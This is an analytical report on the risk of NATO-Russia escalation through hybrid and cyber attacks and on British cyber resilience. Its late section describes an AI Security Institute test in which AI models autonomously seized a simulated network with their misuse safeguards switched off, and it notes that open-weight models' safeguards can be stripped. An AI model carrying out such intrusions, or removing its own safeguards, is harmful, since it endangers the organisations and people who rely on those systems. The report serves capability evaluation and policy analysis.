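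The stability-instability paradox is that nuclear deterrence can make smaller attacks feel safer. If two states both know that an all-out war would destroy them, each may expect the other to avoid a drastic response to a smaller attack. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil. The two countries fought for weeks but kept the war limited. Sukin and Hedgecock suggest that a similar but looser logic may apply between conventional war and the grey zone.

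A state that relies on the paradox expects small attacks to stay small, but Schelling's threat frightens an opponent only if small attacks might escalate. If Russian planners feel protected by their nuclear weapons, they may authorise more attacks, each seemingly safe on its own.

### An illustrative sum

Suppose every incident has the same chance, *p*, of starting a war, and the incidents do not affect one another. The chance that one incident does not start a war is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of *n* incidents starts a war is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

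| Chance per incident | One a day for a year (365) | Two a day for a year (730) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30.6% | 51.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

If each incident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to war, doubling the number of incidents nearly doubles the yearly risk, even though each incident is no more dangerous than before. This is the simplest way Russia's "scaling up" could make war more likely.

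Nobody knows the real value of *p*, however, and the absence of war so far is compatible with either almost no risk or a very large one. If Russia had carried out one incident a day from February 2022 until Keast-Butler spoke, there would have been roughly 1,500. With *p* at 1 in 500, Europe would still have had about a 5% chance of getting through all of them without a war. A much higher value is therefore unlikely, but even 1 in 500 would mean a yearly risk of about 52%.

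It is wrong to treat every incident as equally dangerous. Scanning a company's network carries almost no risk of war, so Russia could double the number of scans without raising the risk much. Putting an incendiary device on a plane is far more dangerous. The calculation also leaves out British and allied operations, which Russia could misread too.

The danger of an incident also depends on what else has happened recently. A cable break that would mainly concern the police and the cable's owner in a quiet month could be far more dangerous if missiles had just landed in Poland and ministers already suspected a coordinated attack.

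Repeated contact may also change *p*. Officials can learn how the other side usually reacts, practise consulting their allies and become better at recognising accidents. But an attacker who goes unpunished may try something worse, and a government that has tolerated many attacks may feel unable to tolerate another.

### How states have responded to cyberattacks

The best-known evidence for restraint comes from lists of cyber operations between rival states. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) found that only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals had engaged in cyber conflict, mostly on a limited scale. In a count from the Council on Foreign Relations, 78% of recorded cyber actions drew no counterstrike. States responded to 17 actions with cyber operations, only two of which were more severe than the original action, and to seven by conventional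 means.

In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. Rivals retaliated in cyberspace within a year in 89 cases, about a third. In 54 of those, the response was minor, such as defacing a website. Retaliation generally matched the severity of the original attack.

Valeriano and Jensen argue that cyber operations can even replace a more dangerous response. After Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border in November 2015, a wave of traffic overwhelmed Turkish banks and government websites. Russia also imposed economic sanctions, but it did not attack Turkish forces. That restraint is encouraging because the shooting was deliberate and a Russian pilot died. However, the case does not show that Russia would have used missiles if it had been unable to launch cyberattacks.

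The later version of the dataset covers 2000 to 2020. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* gives a total of 433 incidents, although the journal article by Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023) gives 429. About 61% were espionage and 28% simple disruption. No incident scored above six on a severity scale of one to ten, where ten means mass deaths caused directly by a cyberattack.

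These figures are good evidence that states usually do not go to war over hacking, but they are less useful for judging Europe in 2026. The data end before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and omit arson, cable damage and drones. They also leave out criminals and other non-state attackers, so they would miss many of the groups that now act in Russia's interest. A list of retaliation also cannot show how often a government nearly retaliated, or held back only because it misunderstood what had happened.

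Studies of open war have also found little connection between hacking and fighting. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017) compared cyberattacks with military operations and found no discernible pattern of one side's hackers responding to the other's, or to events on the battlefield. An article in the Small Wars Journal (2026) concluded that cyberattacks had not caused escalation in recent wars involving Russia, Hamas and Israel. But those opponents were already using bombs and missiles, so their wars cannot show whether a cyberattack might turn peace into war.

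*Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath, 2026) seems to contradict the earlier studies. It labelled 33 of 54 cases escalatory, 15 not escalatory and six ineligible. It found more escalation because it counted campaigns that intensified without approaching armed conflict. Both findings can be true, because states may often intensify their cyberattacks on each other but rarely go to war over them. A claim that cyberattacks do or don't "escalate" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of escalation.

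### Why hacking may be a poor way to escalate

Borghard and Lonergan offer a technical explanation for the restraint. A state that wants to retaliate forcefully with a cyberattack needs access to an important target at that moment, and gaining it can take months. Cyber tools often work against only one type of system, and a software update can make them useless. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said that its capabilities rarely lasted six months.

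Even a successful cyberattack usually has limited, reversible effects. Using a hacking tool also reveals it and may end valuable spying on the same network. Governments therefore have reasons to hold back, and leaders have time to calm down while hackers look for new ways in. Governments can respond with conventional force, but this seldom seems worth the risk. Borghard and Lonergan cite only two examples: American drone strikes on Islamic State's cyber operatives in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither group was a state able to respond with a major war.

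Borghard and Lonergan give reasons why it is difficult to escalate deliberately from minor to major cyberattacks. Their reasoning applies less well to accidental escalation, because a government can misunderstand even an ineffective attack. Some of the practical obstacles to deliberate escalation may also shrink if AI finds software flaws as quickly as Horne expects. Borghard and Lonergan accept that states might see the harm from an attack differently. They also identify a dangerous exception, which is that in a serious crisis, a government that wants to escalate but has no suitable cyber option may use missiles.

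Healey and Jervis (2020) argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that the situation determines which effect is stronger. Cyber operations, they write, can release pressure in relatively calm times but can also spark a crisis or bring more dangerous capabilities into one. By "escalation inversion" they mean that features which calm a minor dispute may speed up a major one. For instance, a state with secret access to an opponent's network can use it for a harmless-looking response in peacetime, but on the eve of war may be tempted to strike before it loses that access. If they are right, twenty years of restraint in peacetime would be a poor guide to a confrontation between Russia and NATO.

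### What people choose in experiments

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 Americans online about hypothetical attacks on US infrastructure, varying the damage and whether the attack came from hackers, aircraft or nuclear weapons. In an article for Good Authority, they reported that when the attack killed thousands of people, 42% supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack, compared with 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear one.

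The method of attack therefore mattered even when the death toll did not change. Kreps and Schneider suggested that people may find deadly hacking hard to imagine or may doubt that anyone can identify the culprit. Hedgecock and Sukin noted in *Responding to Uncertainty* that the reason remains unclear, because other research found similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism. Two in five respondents were still prepared to bomb another country after a cyberattack, and a government may do so without majority support.

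In another experiment (The Monkey Cage, 2018), 800 online respondents chose how to react in a crisis. About 52% preferred to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted more aggressive action. Jensen and Valeriano concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer a way out of escalation (*What do we know about cyber escalation?*, 2019). Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt later tested the idea with an experimental war game (*How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures*, 2024).

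A critique from the Institute for Defense Analyses argued that the earlier studies could not support such a conclusion about military crises because their designs did not test it. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* made the same case, citing the lack of experience with cyber operations in a military crisis between nuclear-armed equals. The objection is strong because a volunteer who chooses the cautious option on a screen has not lost any soldiers and has no generals warning that waiting another hour may be too late.

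Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied a situation closer to such a crisis, using a war game with 580 players. Fear that their own nuclear systems could be hacked did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. Players who believed they could hack the enemy's nuclear systems were a greater danger, because overconfidence encouraged them to attack more aggressively. Intelligence about an opponent's weaknesses might therefore increase the risk that, according to Keast-Butler, GCHQ helps to manage.

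The experiment most relevant to Russia's methods appeared a month before her speech. Sukin and Hedgecock asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy to imagine an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. It was either an armed attack or a cyberattack, and it came from Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no named sponsor. Each cadet then chose a response, from doing nothing to an armed attack on a state.

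Of the cadets who read about a cyberattack, 40.7% chose a response that the researchers classed as escalation, compared with 5.0% of those who read about an armed attack. Cadets also chose escalation more often when the attackers were insurgents (27.5%) than when they were Iran's army (13.5%). But fewer favoured the most extreme response, an armed attack on Iran, when the attackers were insurgents with known Iranian backing (7%) than when they were Iran's army (27%).

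The first result partly reflects how the researchers defined escalation. They counted a response only if it was stronger than the attack, such as an armed attack in answer to a cyberattack. A cadet who read about an armed attack by Iran's army could not escalate, because the list of responses contained nothing stronger. Sukin and Hedgecock also compared their results with random choices. After a cyberattack by Iranian-backed insurgents, 54% escalated, while random answers would have produced 43%. The effect remains after this check, but it is smaller than it appears from the headline percentages.

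For Europe, the experiment suggests frequent, limited retaliation rather than a sudden leap to war. That is moderately reassuring about any single incident, but less so about a long campaign in which each government might answer the other's last move with something slightly stronger. The cadets made only one decision each, and Iran, unlike Russia, had no nuclear weapons. Sukin and Hedgecock suggested that results might differ for Russian-sponsored operatives in Eastern Europe.

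### Przewodów, November 2022

Real crises in Poland show how leaders acted when lives and alliances were at stake. On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in the Polish village of Przewodów, about six kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. The Associated Press, citing a senior American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but withdrew the report the next day. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, also blamed Russia and called for action.

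Several conditions for a disastrous mistake were now in place. People had died on NATO territory, Russia was firing missiles nearby, and an apparently well-informed source had named the wrong culprit. Poland raised the readiness of some military units and considered requesting consultations under Article 4.

Polish and American leaders did not commit to the first account. President Joe Biden said within hours that the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day, Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said it had probably been a Ukrainian air defence missile and that they saw no sign of a deliberate attack. Stoltenberg still held Russia ultimately responsible, because Ukraine had been defending itself. Poland then decided not to invoke Article 4.

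The allies quickly corrected the mistake using tracking data and wreckage. They also had no military reason to act that night, since nothing suggested more missiles were heading for Poland. After an unexplained explosion on the seabed, they might have had no useful evidence for months. It was less clear how they would react when a Russian weapon crossed the border.

### The drones of September 2025

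On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down several. Poland closed airports, including Warsaw's main one, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that the country was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War.

This time nobody seriously disputed that the drones were Russian, but their purpose was uncertain. Poland said Russia had sent them deliberately. Russia's defence ministry denied having planned to hit targets in Poland and offered to consult the Polish authorities. Belarus said electronic jamming had sent some drones off course. US President Donald Trump suggested the incursion could have been a mistake, but Polish ministers rejected that idea.

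Many of the drones were cheap decoys without explosives, and nobody died. The most visible damage was to a house in the village of Wyryki. Polish officials later acknowledged that a missile from a Polish fighter jet had probably hit it. If that missile had killed the people inside, the public might have blamed a Russian drone and demanded that ministers retaliate before investigators had examined the wreckage.

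The allies shot at the drones but not at Russian launch sites. Poland invoked Article 4, a visible response that did not commit governments to fighting. NATO also strengthened its air defences through its Eastern Sentry operation. Restraint was easier because the drones had done little harm and shooting them down killed no pilots.

The two cases suggest that governments can absorb a serious incident when they have time, evidence and a response short of war. But experience does not guarantee agreement. On 1 December 2026, according to the Associated Press, the allies still had no consensus on how to respond to the Russian cruise missiles that had fallen in Poland in November. Neither the 2022 case nor the 2025 one provides a value for *p*, because every crisis so far involving direct fighting between Russia and NATO has ended peacefully. Luck also played a part, since the allies did not control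 where the missile landed in 2022 or how many drones carried explosives in 2025.

### Can anyone test the claim?

Outsiders cannot check Keast-Butler's comparison with earlier years, because she gave no probability and GCHQ has not published an estimate for any of those years. Later events would not show whether she was right either, because a 5% risk, for example, would usually pass without a war, and a leader could start a war deliberately rather than by miscalculation.

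Public evidence shows that some conditions for a mistake are present. Drones and missiles have entered NATO territory, Russia has used poorly controlled proxies, and neither side has defined exactly which hybrid acts would bring a military response. These facts make it reasonable to call the risk serious, but they do not establish that it was as high as at any time since the mid-1990s. Governments have also become more experienced at handling such incidents, and nobody can measure how far that experience offsets the dangers.

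A better test of whether Keast-Butler was right about the danger may have to wait until historians can see what Russian and NATO leaders believed about each other in May 2026, if they ever can. In 1990 an American advisory board reviewed the intelligence on the 1983 war scare and concluded that the United States might have underestimated how frightened Soviet leaders were. The public could not read its report until 2015.

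## Whether the West could lose a conflict in cyberspace

The Associated Press paraphrased the warning as saying that the West "risks losing" the conflict in cyberspace, but did not explain what losing would involve. Nobody can capture cyberspace the way an army captures a capital. In his June 2026 lecture at RUSI, Horne said that companies will never be done investing in cybersecurity, according to The Record. He wanted them to treat hacking as a contest against an opponent rather than a risk to manage. A country can't suffer a final defeat in a contest that never ends, but it can still be badly hurt.

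Losing could mean at least three different things.

| Meaning | What would happen | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual weakening | Steady theft and disruption make a country poorer and less capable | Losses large enough to affect national output, or stolen designs turning up in a rival's weapons and products |
| Failure in a crisis | Power, water, health care or payments stop when the country most needs them | Long outages in several services at once, with backups and manual control failing too |
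| Deterrence | A government abandons a policy, such as arming Ukraine, because it fears attacks | Ministers' papers or testimony showing that this fear changed a decision |

A country could suffer one of these without the others. Thieves could cost it billions without causing any power cuts, or its ministers could back down because they feared an attack that never came.

### What the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost

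The best British measure of how much one cyberattack can cost is the criminal attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in late August 2025, which stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a body that grades the severity of cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Nation states responsible for 'nationally significant' cyber attacks against UK*. The centre put the cost of that year's attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op at between £270 million and £440 million.

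The British economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, so the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost about 0.06% of annual output. It would take around 16 attacks of that size in a year to cost 1%. The comparison is rough, because a company's losses are not the same as lost national output, but it gives an idea of the scale of attack needed to weaken the whole economy. The harm was much worse for the carmaker's suppliers, many of them small firms that could not survive long without orders. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company to help keep the suppliers in business.

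No public evidence connects the attack on Jaguar Land Rover with the Russian state, but listeners could easily have thought otherwise when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, spoke at the CYBERUK conference in April 2026. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) described hostile states that prefer to "quietly hollow us out" and immediately asked the audience to think about Jaguar Land Rover. But he then called the attack criminality and compared it to masked gangs smashing up car dealerships.

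A hostile state could still learn from it. Criminals usually want a victim to recover enough to pay them, but a state could attack several manufacturers on the same day and destroy their data. The attackers in Poland hit about 30 energy sites in one day, so such coordination is possible.

Losses from theft are harder to estimate than losses from disruption. A company whose designs have been copied still has the designs, and it may not find out for years why a competitor caught up. Gradual weakening would therefore be the hardest kind of defeat to notice, and the absence of a visible crisis is poor evidence that it isn't happening. China is probably a greater danger than Russia when it comes to theft.

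### Hidden access and a crisis

In his RUSI lecture, Horne said hostile states were gaining footholds throughout British critical infrastructure that could let them cause "mass disruption in a time of conflict". He also said Britain was "to some degree" already fighting tomorrow's conflicts in cyberspace. The Record noted that British intelligence had been much more guarded than Washington about disclosing such intrusions, partly because announcing them may help the intruders.

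Horne said that the targets of physical attacks in any future conflict would come from intelligence gathered today. An intruder who copies the plans of a gas terminal disrupts nothing at the time, but a missile crew could later use those plans to choose which building to hit, even if the intruder has since been removed.

Horne's clearest example of pre-positioning was Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments link to the Chinese state. It broke into American infrastructure operators and in some cases kept its access for at least five years. It mostly used the administrative tools already on its victims' computers, so its activity looked like routine maintenance. American officials believe it was preparing to disrupt services during a crisis, perhaps over Taiwan. China denies involvement. The best public example for Russia is the large Polish heating plant, where intruders gained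 access in the spring of 2025 and tried to use that access in December.

Neither case shows that an enemy could shut down Britain's essential services. An attacker can lose access when a company replaces a firewall or changes its passwords, so a planner in Moscow cannot be sure which footholds will still work. Horne did not say how many footholds there were, how many belonged to Russia, or how many reached operational technology.

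His other warning, from April, was about recovery. TechRadar quoted him as saying that in or near a conflict, the UK would probably face "hacktivist attacks at scale", with effects like those of today's ransomware but no option to pay a ransom. Criminals who lock a company's files usually hold a key that can unlock them, but an attacker who wants to damage the country has no reason to keep one.

He also expected these attacks to be about as sophisticated as current ransomware. That would be a big improvement for groups like the one at Bremanger, whose methods Norway's security service called unsophisticated. The groups could reach that level themselves, or state hackers could pose as activists.

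Companies can recover from a cyberattack without paying a ransom. The NotPetya malware of 2017 demanded a ransom, but paying it could not restore the data. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It was lucky that a power cut had disconnected its office in Ghana from the network, because that office held the only surviving copy of an essential directory.

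Many simultaneous attacks would slow recovery. The NCSC helped with an average of six or seven incidents a week in the year to August 2026. If several hundred organisations needed help in the same week, they would compete for the same specialists and replacement equipment. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) described a "cascading" crisis in which attacks spread between sectors. Hospitals need electricity, power companies need telephone networks, and telephone masts need electricity once their batteries run down. Essential services could plausibly fail together in this way, but a cyberattack has never caused this in Britain.

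### Old government systems

The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, reported in January 2025 that independent reviewers had found significant gaps in the cyber resilience of 58 critical government computer systems. Departments were also using at least 228 "legacy" systems, which are old and difficult to maintain or secure, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, lists legacy infrastructure among the main obstacles to British cyber resilience.

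On the night of 26 November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions, one of the UK's largest government departments, detected an attempt to get into its systems. The department, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, took a range of services offline as a precaution, and several were still offline two days later. Pensions and benefits continued to arrive as normal, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026).

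The department lost some of its online services but kept paying claimants, which is its most important function. If payments had stopped for a fortnight, many claimants could not have bought food. The government has not said who was responsible, so the attack is evidence about British resilience but not about Russia. The same is true of another recent case mentioned by The Korea Times, in which British meat suppliers said their fridges had warmed up overnight after hackers targeted software that supermarkets across Europe use.

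### What happened in Ukraine

Russian hackers have not decided the war in Ukraine, which is the best test of what they can achieve in wartime. About an hour before the full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, they attacked a satellite internet network that the American company Viasat owned and Ukraine's armed forces used. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working after malicious commands overwrote part of their memory. In Germany, about 5,800 wind turbines lost their remote connection but kept turning, much as the Polish turbines did almost four years later.

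The timing strongly favored Russia, and a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official called the result a huge loss of communications at the very start of the war. But Ukrainian commanders had other ways to communicate, the first Starlink satellite terminals arrived within days, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

In December 2023, hackers attacked Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, which had about 24 million subscribers. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the network since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers. Customers lost phone and internet connections, and air raid sirens failed in parts of the Kyiv region. The company restored most services within about a week. The security service said the attack did not badly affect the armed forces, which used other means of communication.

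Smaller attacks could be more dangerous to civilians. In January 2024 hackers interfered with heating controllers in Lviv, and more than 600 apartment buildings went without heat for about two days in freezing weather. The attackers in Poland may have wanted to cause similar harm. But Russian missiles and drones have caused far longer and wider power cuts in Ukraine than any hacker has, because a large transformer destroyed in a strike can take many months to replace, while engineers can often close a circuit breaker opened by hackers within hours by hand.

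Ukraine had advantages that Britain may lack. Its engineers had dealt with Russian attacks on the power grid since 2015. A week before the invasion, its parliament changed the law to let the government copy important data to servers abroad. Western companies and agencies supplied equipment, intelligence and specialists, often free of charge. In a crisis affecting all of NATO, those specialists might be busy at home.

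A more serious problem with applying Ukraine's experience to Britain is that Russia was already bombing Ukraine, so hacking added less. In a confrontation short of war, Moscow could not bomb a British power station without risking war with NATO, so hacking might be among the strongest measures it was willing to use. Ukrainians also put up with blackouts because they were fighting for their country's survival. British voters might be less patient if they lost heating because of their government's policy towards another country.

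### Whether hacking could change policy

Russia could deter a government from helping Ukraine by persuading ministers that doing so might lead to a national blackout, without having to cause one. There is no sign that this worked in Denmark. After hackers burst a pipe near Køge, the country remained one of the largest donors to Ukraine relative to the size of its economy. In May 2026 Keast-Butler described Britain as "steadfast" in its support, according to the text in ThePrint.

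Fear of Russia has affected Western decisions before. The United States hesitated for many months before supplying Ukraine with long-range ATACMS missiles, and did not let Ukraine fire them into Russia until November 2024, because American officials worried about a direct war and nuclear escalation. There is no public evidence that hacking played a significant part in these decisions, but ministers who quietly drop an idea leave little record of it, and British government papers usually stay closed for 20 years. Outsiders can therefore infer less from a lack of evidence about deterrence than about the other ways the West could lose.

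Western governments can also threaten Russia, but outsiders can't judge how much the National Cyber Force's secret operations restrain Moscow. Public operations have had mixed results. In July 2025, police in Europe and North America took offline more than 100 servers used by NoName057(16), but the group was soon attacking websites again. Later that month, hackers opposed to the war showed that Russia is vulnerable too by forcing the airline Aeroflot to cancel dozens of flights. Aeroflot recovered within days, and the war continued.

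The ability to hit back may discourage a large attack, but it would not restore a British water supply that an attack had shut down. It is less useful against groups that Moscow controls loosely, since they may not care what happens to Russian computers.

### The Zero Energy test

Most of the evidence from Ukraine dates from before AI models could carry out long attacks by themselves. The AI-written wiper used in Poland in December 2025 was slow and clumsy. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network.

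AISI had spent five months on the network, called Zero Energy, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI did not plant a weakness for the models to find. Each model had to recover the research division's main administrator's scrambled password, which an attacker can use to control the division's computers.

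GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and a fault unrelated to the test interrupted another, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took five hours, the figure in Engadget's headline. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, attempts on 100 networks would cost an attacker about $17,000.

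The conditions helped the models in several ways:

- **Access.** A configuration error let them reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though they had no login details.
- **Defenders.** Security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- **Protections.** AISI had turned off a Windows feature that guards stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. It had also disabled the models' own safeguards against misuse.
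- **Size.** The network was small and had no real users, old equipment or cloud login services.

Some of these conditions could also have made the task harder, since old equipment and careless users give attackers more ways in. Help Net Security added that larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

Zero Energy was an office network, so the test did not show that AI could stop a turbine. But it is relevant to the attack on the large heating plant in Poland, where the attackers prepared for months before using the network's management system to send their wiper to the computers. A model that can gain administrative control in a day could make that preparation much shorter. The attackers would still need a way in, and security software might still block the wiper, as it did at the plant.

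The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some British company networks without human help. But he said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

Safeguards on the leading models will not protect those companies for long. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), performed about as well on short cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot monitor how people use it. Haigh expected open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027.

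### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

Martin reported that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. On the scale British analysts use, that means a probability of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. The NCSC also expects China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. However, a single attack on a hospital's office computers would be enough to fulfil the ransomware forecast, and it would not bring Britain close to defeat.

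The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). In these attacks, an AI model uses ordinary hacking tools, checks the results and adjusts its next attempt. Prime Minister Burnham said the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to be AI-enabled, but the government has not explained how AI was used.

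So far the models mostly find familiar weaknesses faster. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), the real attacks using AI that the NCSC observed for its annual review included no new class of attack. Speed alone can still be dangerous, because when a software company publishes a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the fix. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC said the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. Haigh now advises organisations to install fixes within hours.

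Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the government tested AI on its networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used AI to look for errors in the settings of its own research platform.

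The NCSC thinks defenders will keep the structural advantage because they own the systems and can monitor and change them. A company can give an AI model its full source code and a map of its network, while an intruder usually has to work these out. The company can also decide what normal activity looks like and block everything else.

But flaws still have to be fixed once AI finds them, which is especially hard in industrial equipment that owners can rarely stop to update. Small waterworks may have nobody to run the AI or act on what it finds. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to benefit most and those with old technology to fall behind. AI could therefore make banks safer but waterworks less safe, which would help an enemy looking for the easiest way to cause disruption.

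The government plans to close some of the gap with Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. Martin reported that it had allocated £60 million for the first phase, which will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. The government will also spend £70 million on a centre that uses AI to look for weaknesses across infrastructure and the economy. Neither project has a public track record yet.

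### Whether British organisations follow the advice

Keast-Butler wanted cybersecurity to become "ten times more urgent" and advised people to switch to passkeys, which are hard to steal through a fake website because they work only on the genuine one. ITPro reported that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing software, phishing, the misuse of valid accounts or the exploitation of remote-access services. Passkeys are effective against phishing and some misuse of accounts, but they don't protect unpatched firewalls, and many industrial controllers cannot use them. Changing the default passwords and taking the login pages off the internet would have protected the Polish wind farms better than passkeys.

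Horne agrees that the basic problem is neglect. According to RUSI, he said in June that far too many significant incidents were possible "because the fundamentals are not in place". The government's 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey supports this view. About 40% of businesses said they used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Only 27% had a board member responsible for cybersecurity, down from 38% in 2021, and 14% had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers.

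The share of businesses reporting a breach or attack did not change in the 2025/26 survey, which gives little sign of improvement. Companies may still have strengthened their security while attackers became more capable. Most British businesses are also very small, so the survey's averages are a poor guide to the security of a power company, though a hacker may reach the power company through one of its small suppliers.

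Some measures are improving. Certifications under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme covering basic protections, rose by almost 20% in the year to August 2026, according to techUK. At that rate, certifications would grow tenfold in about 13 years. Enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service grew faster, and at its rate would increase tenfold in five and a half years.

In April, Jarvis announced £90 million to strengthen the country's cyber resilience, less than 5% of the estimated cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack. He also announced a voluntary pledge under which major companies would make their boards responsible for cybersecurity and require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials certificates.

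Appeals to urgency may also fail because a company that pays for better security bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its suppliers, its customers and the country. A sensible board may therefore spend less than the country needs, even if its members believe Keast-Butler's warning. Regulation can correct this by making operators meet a minimum standard. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend such regulation to more sectors, but Parliament had not passed it by the end of November 2026, six months after she told businesses to act immediately.
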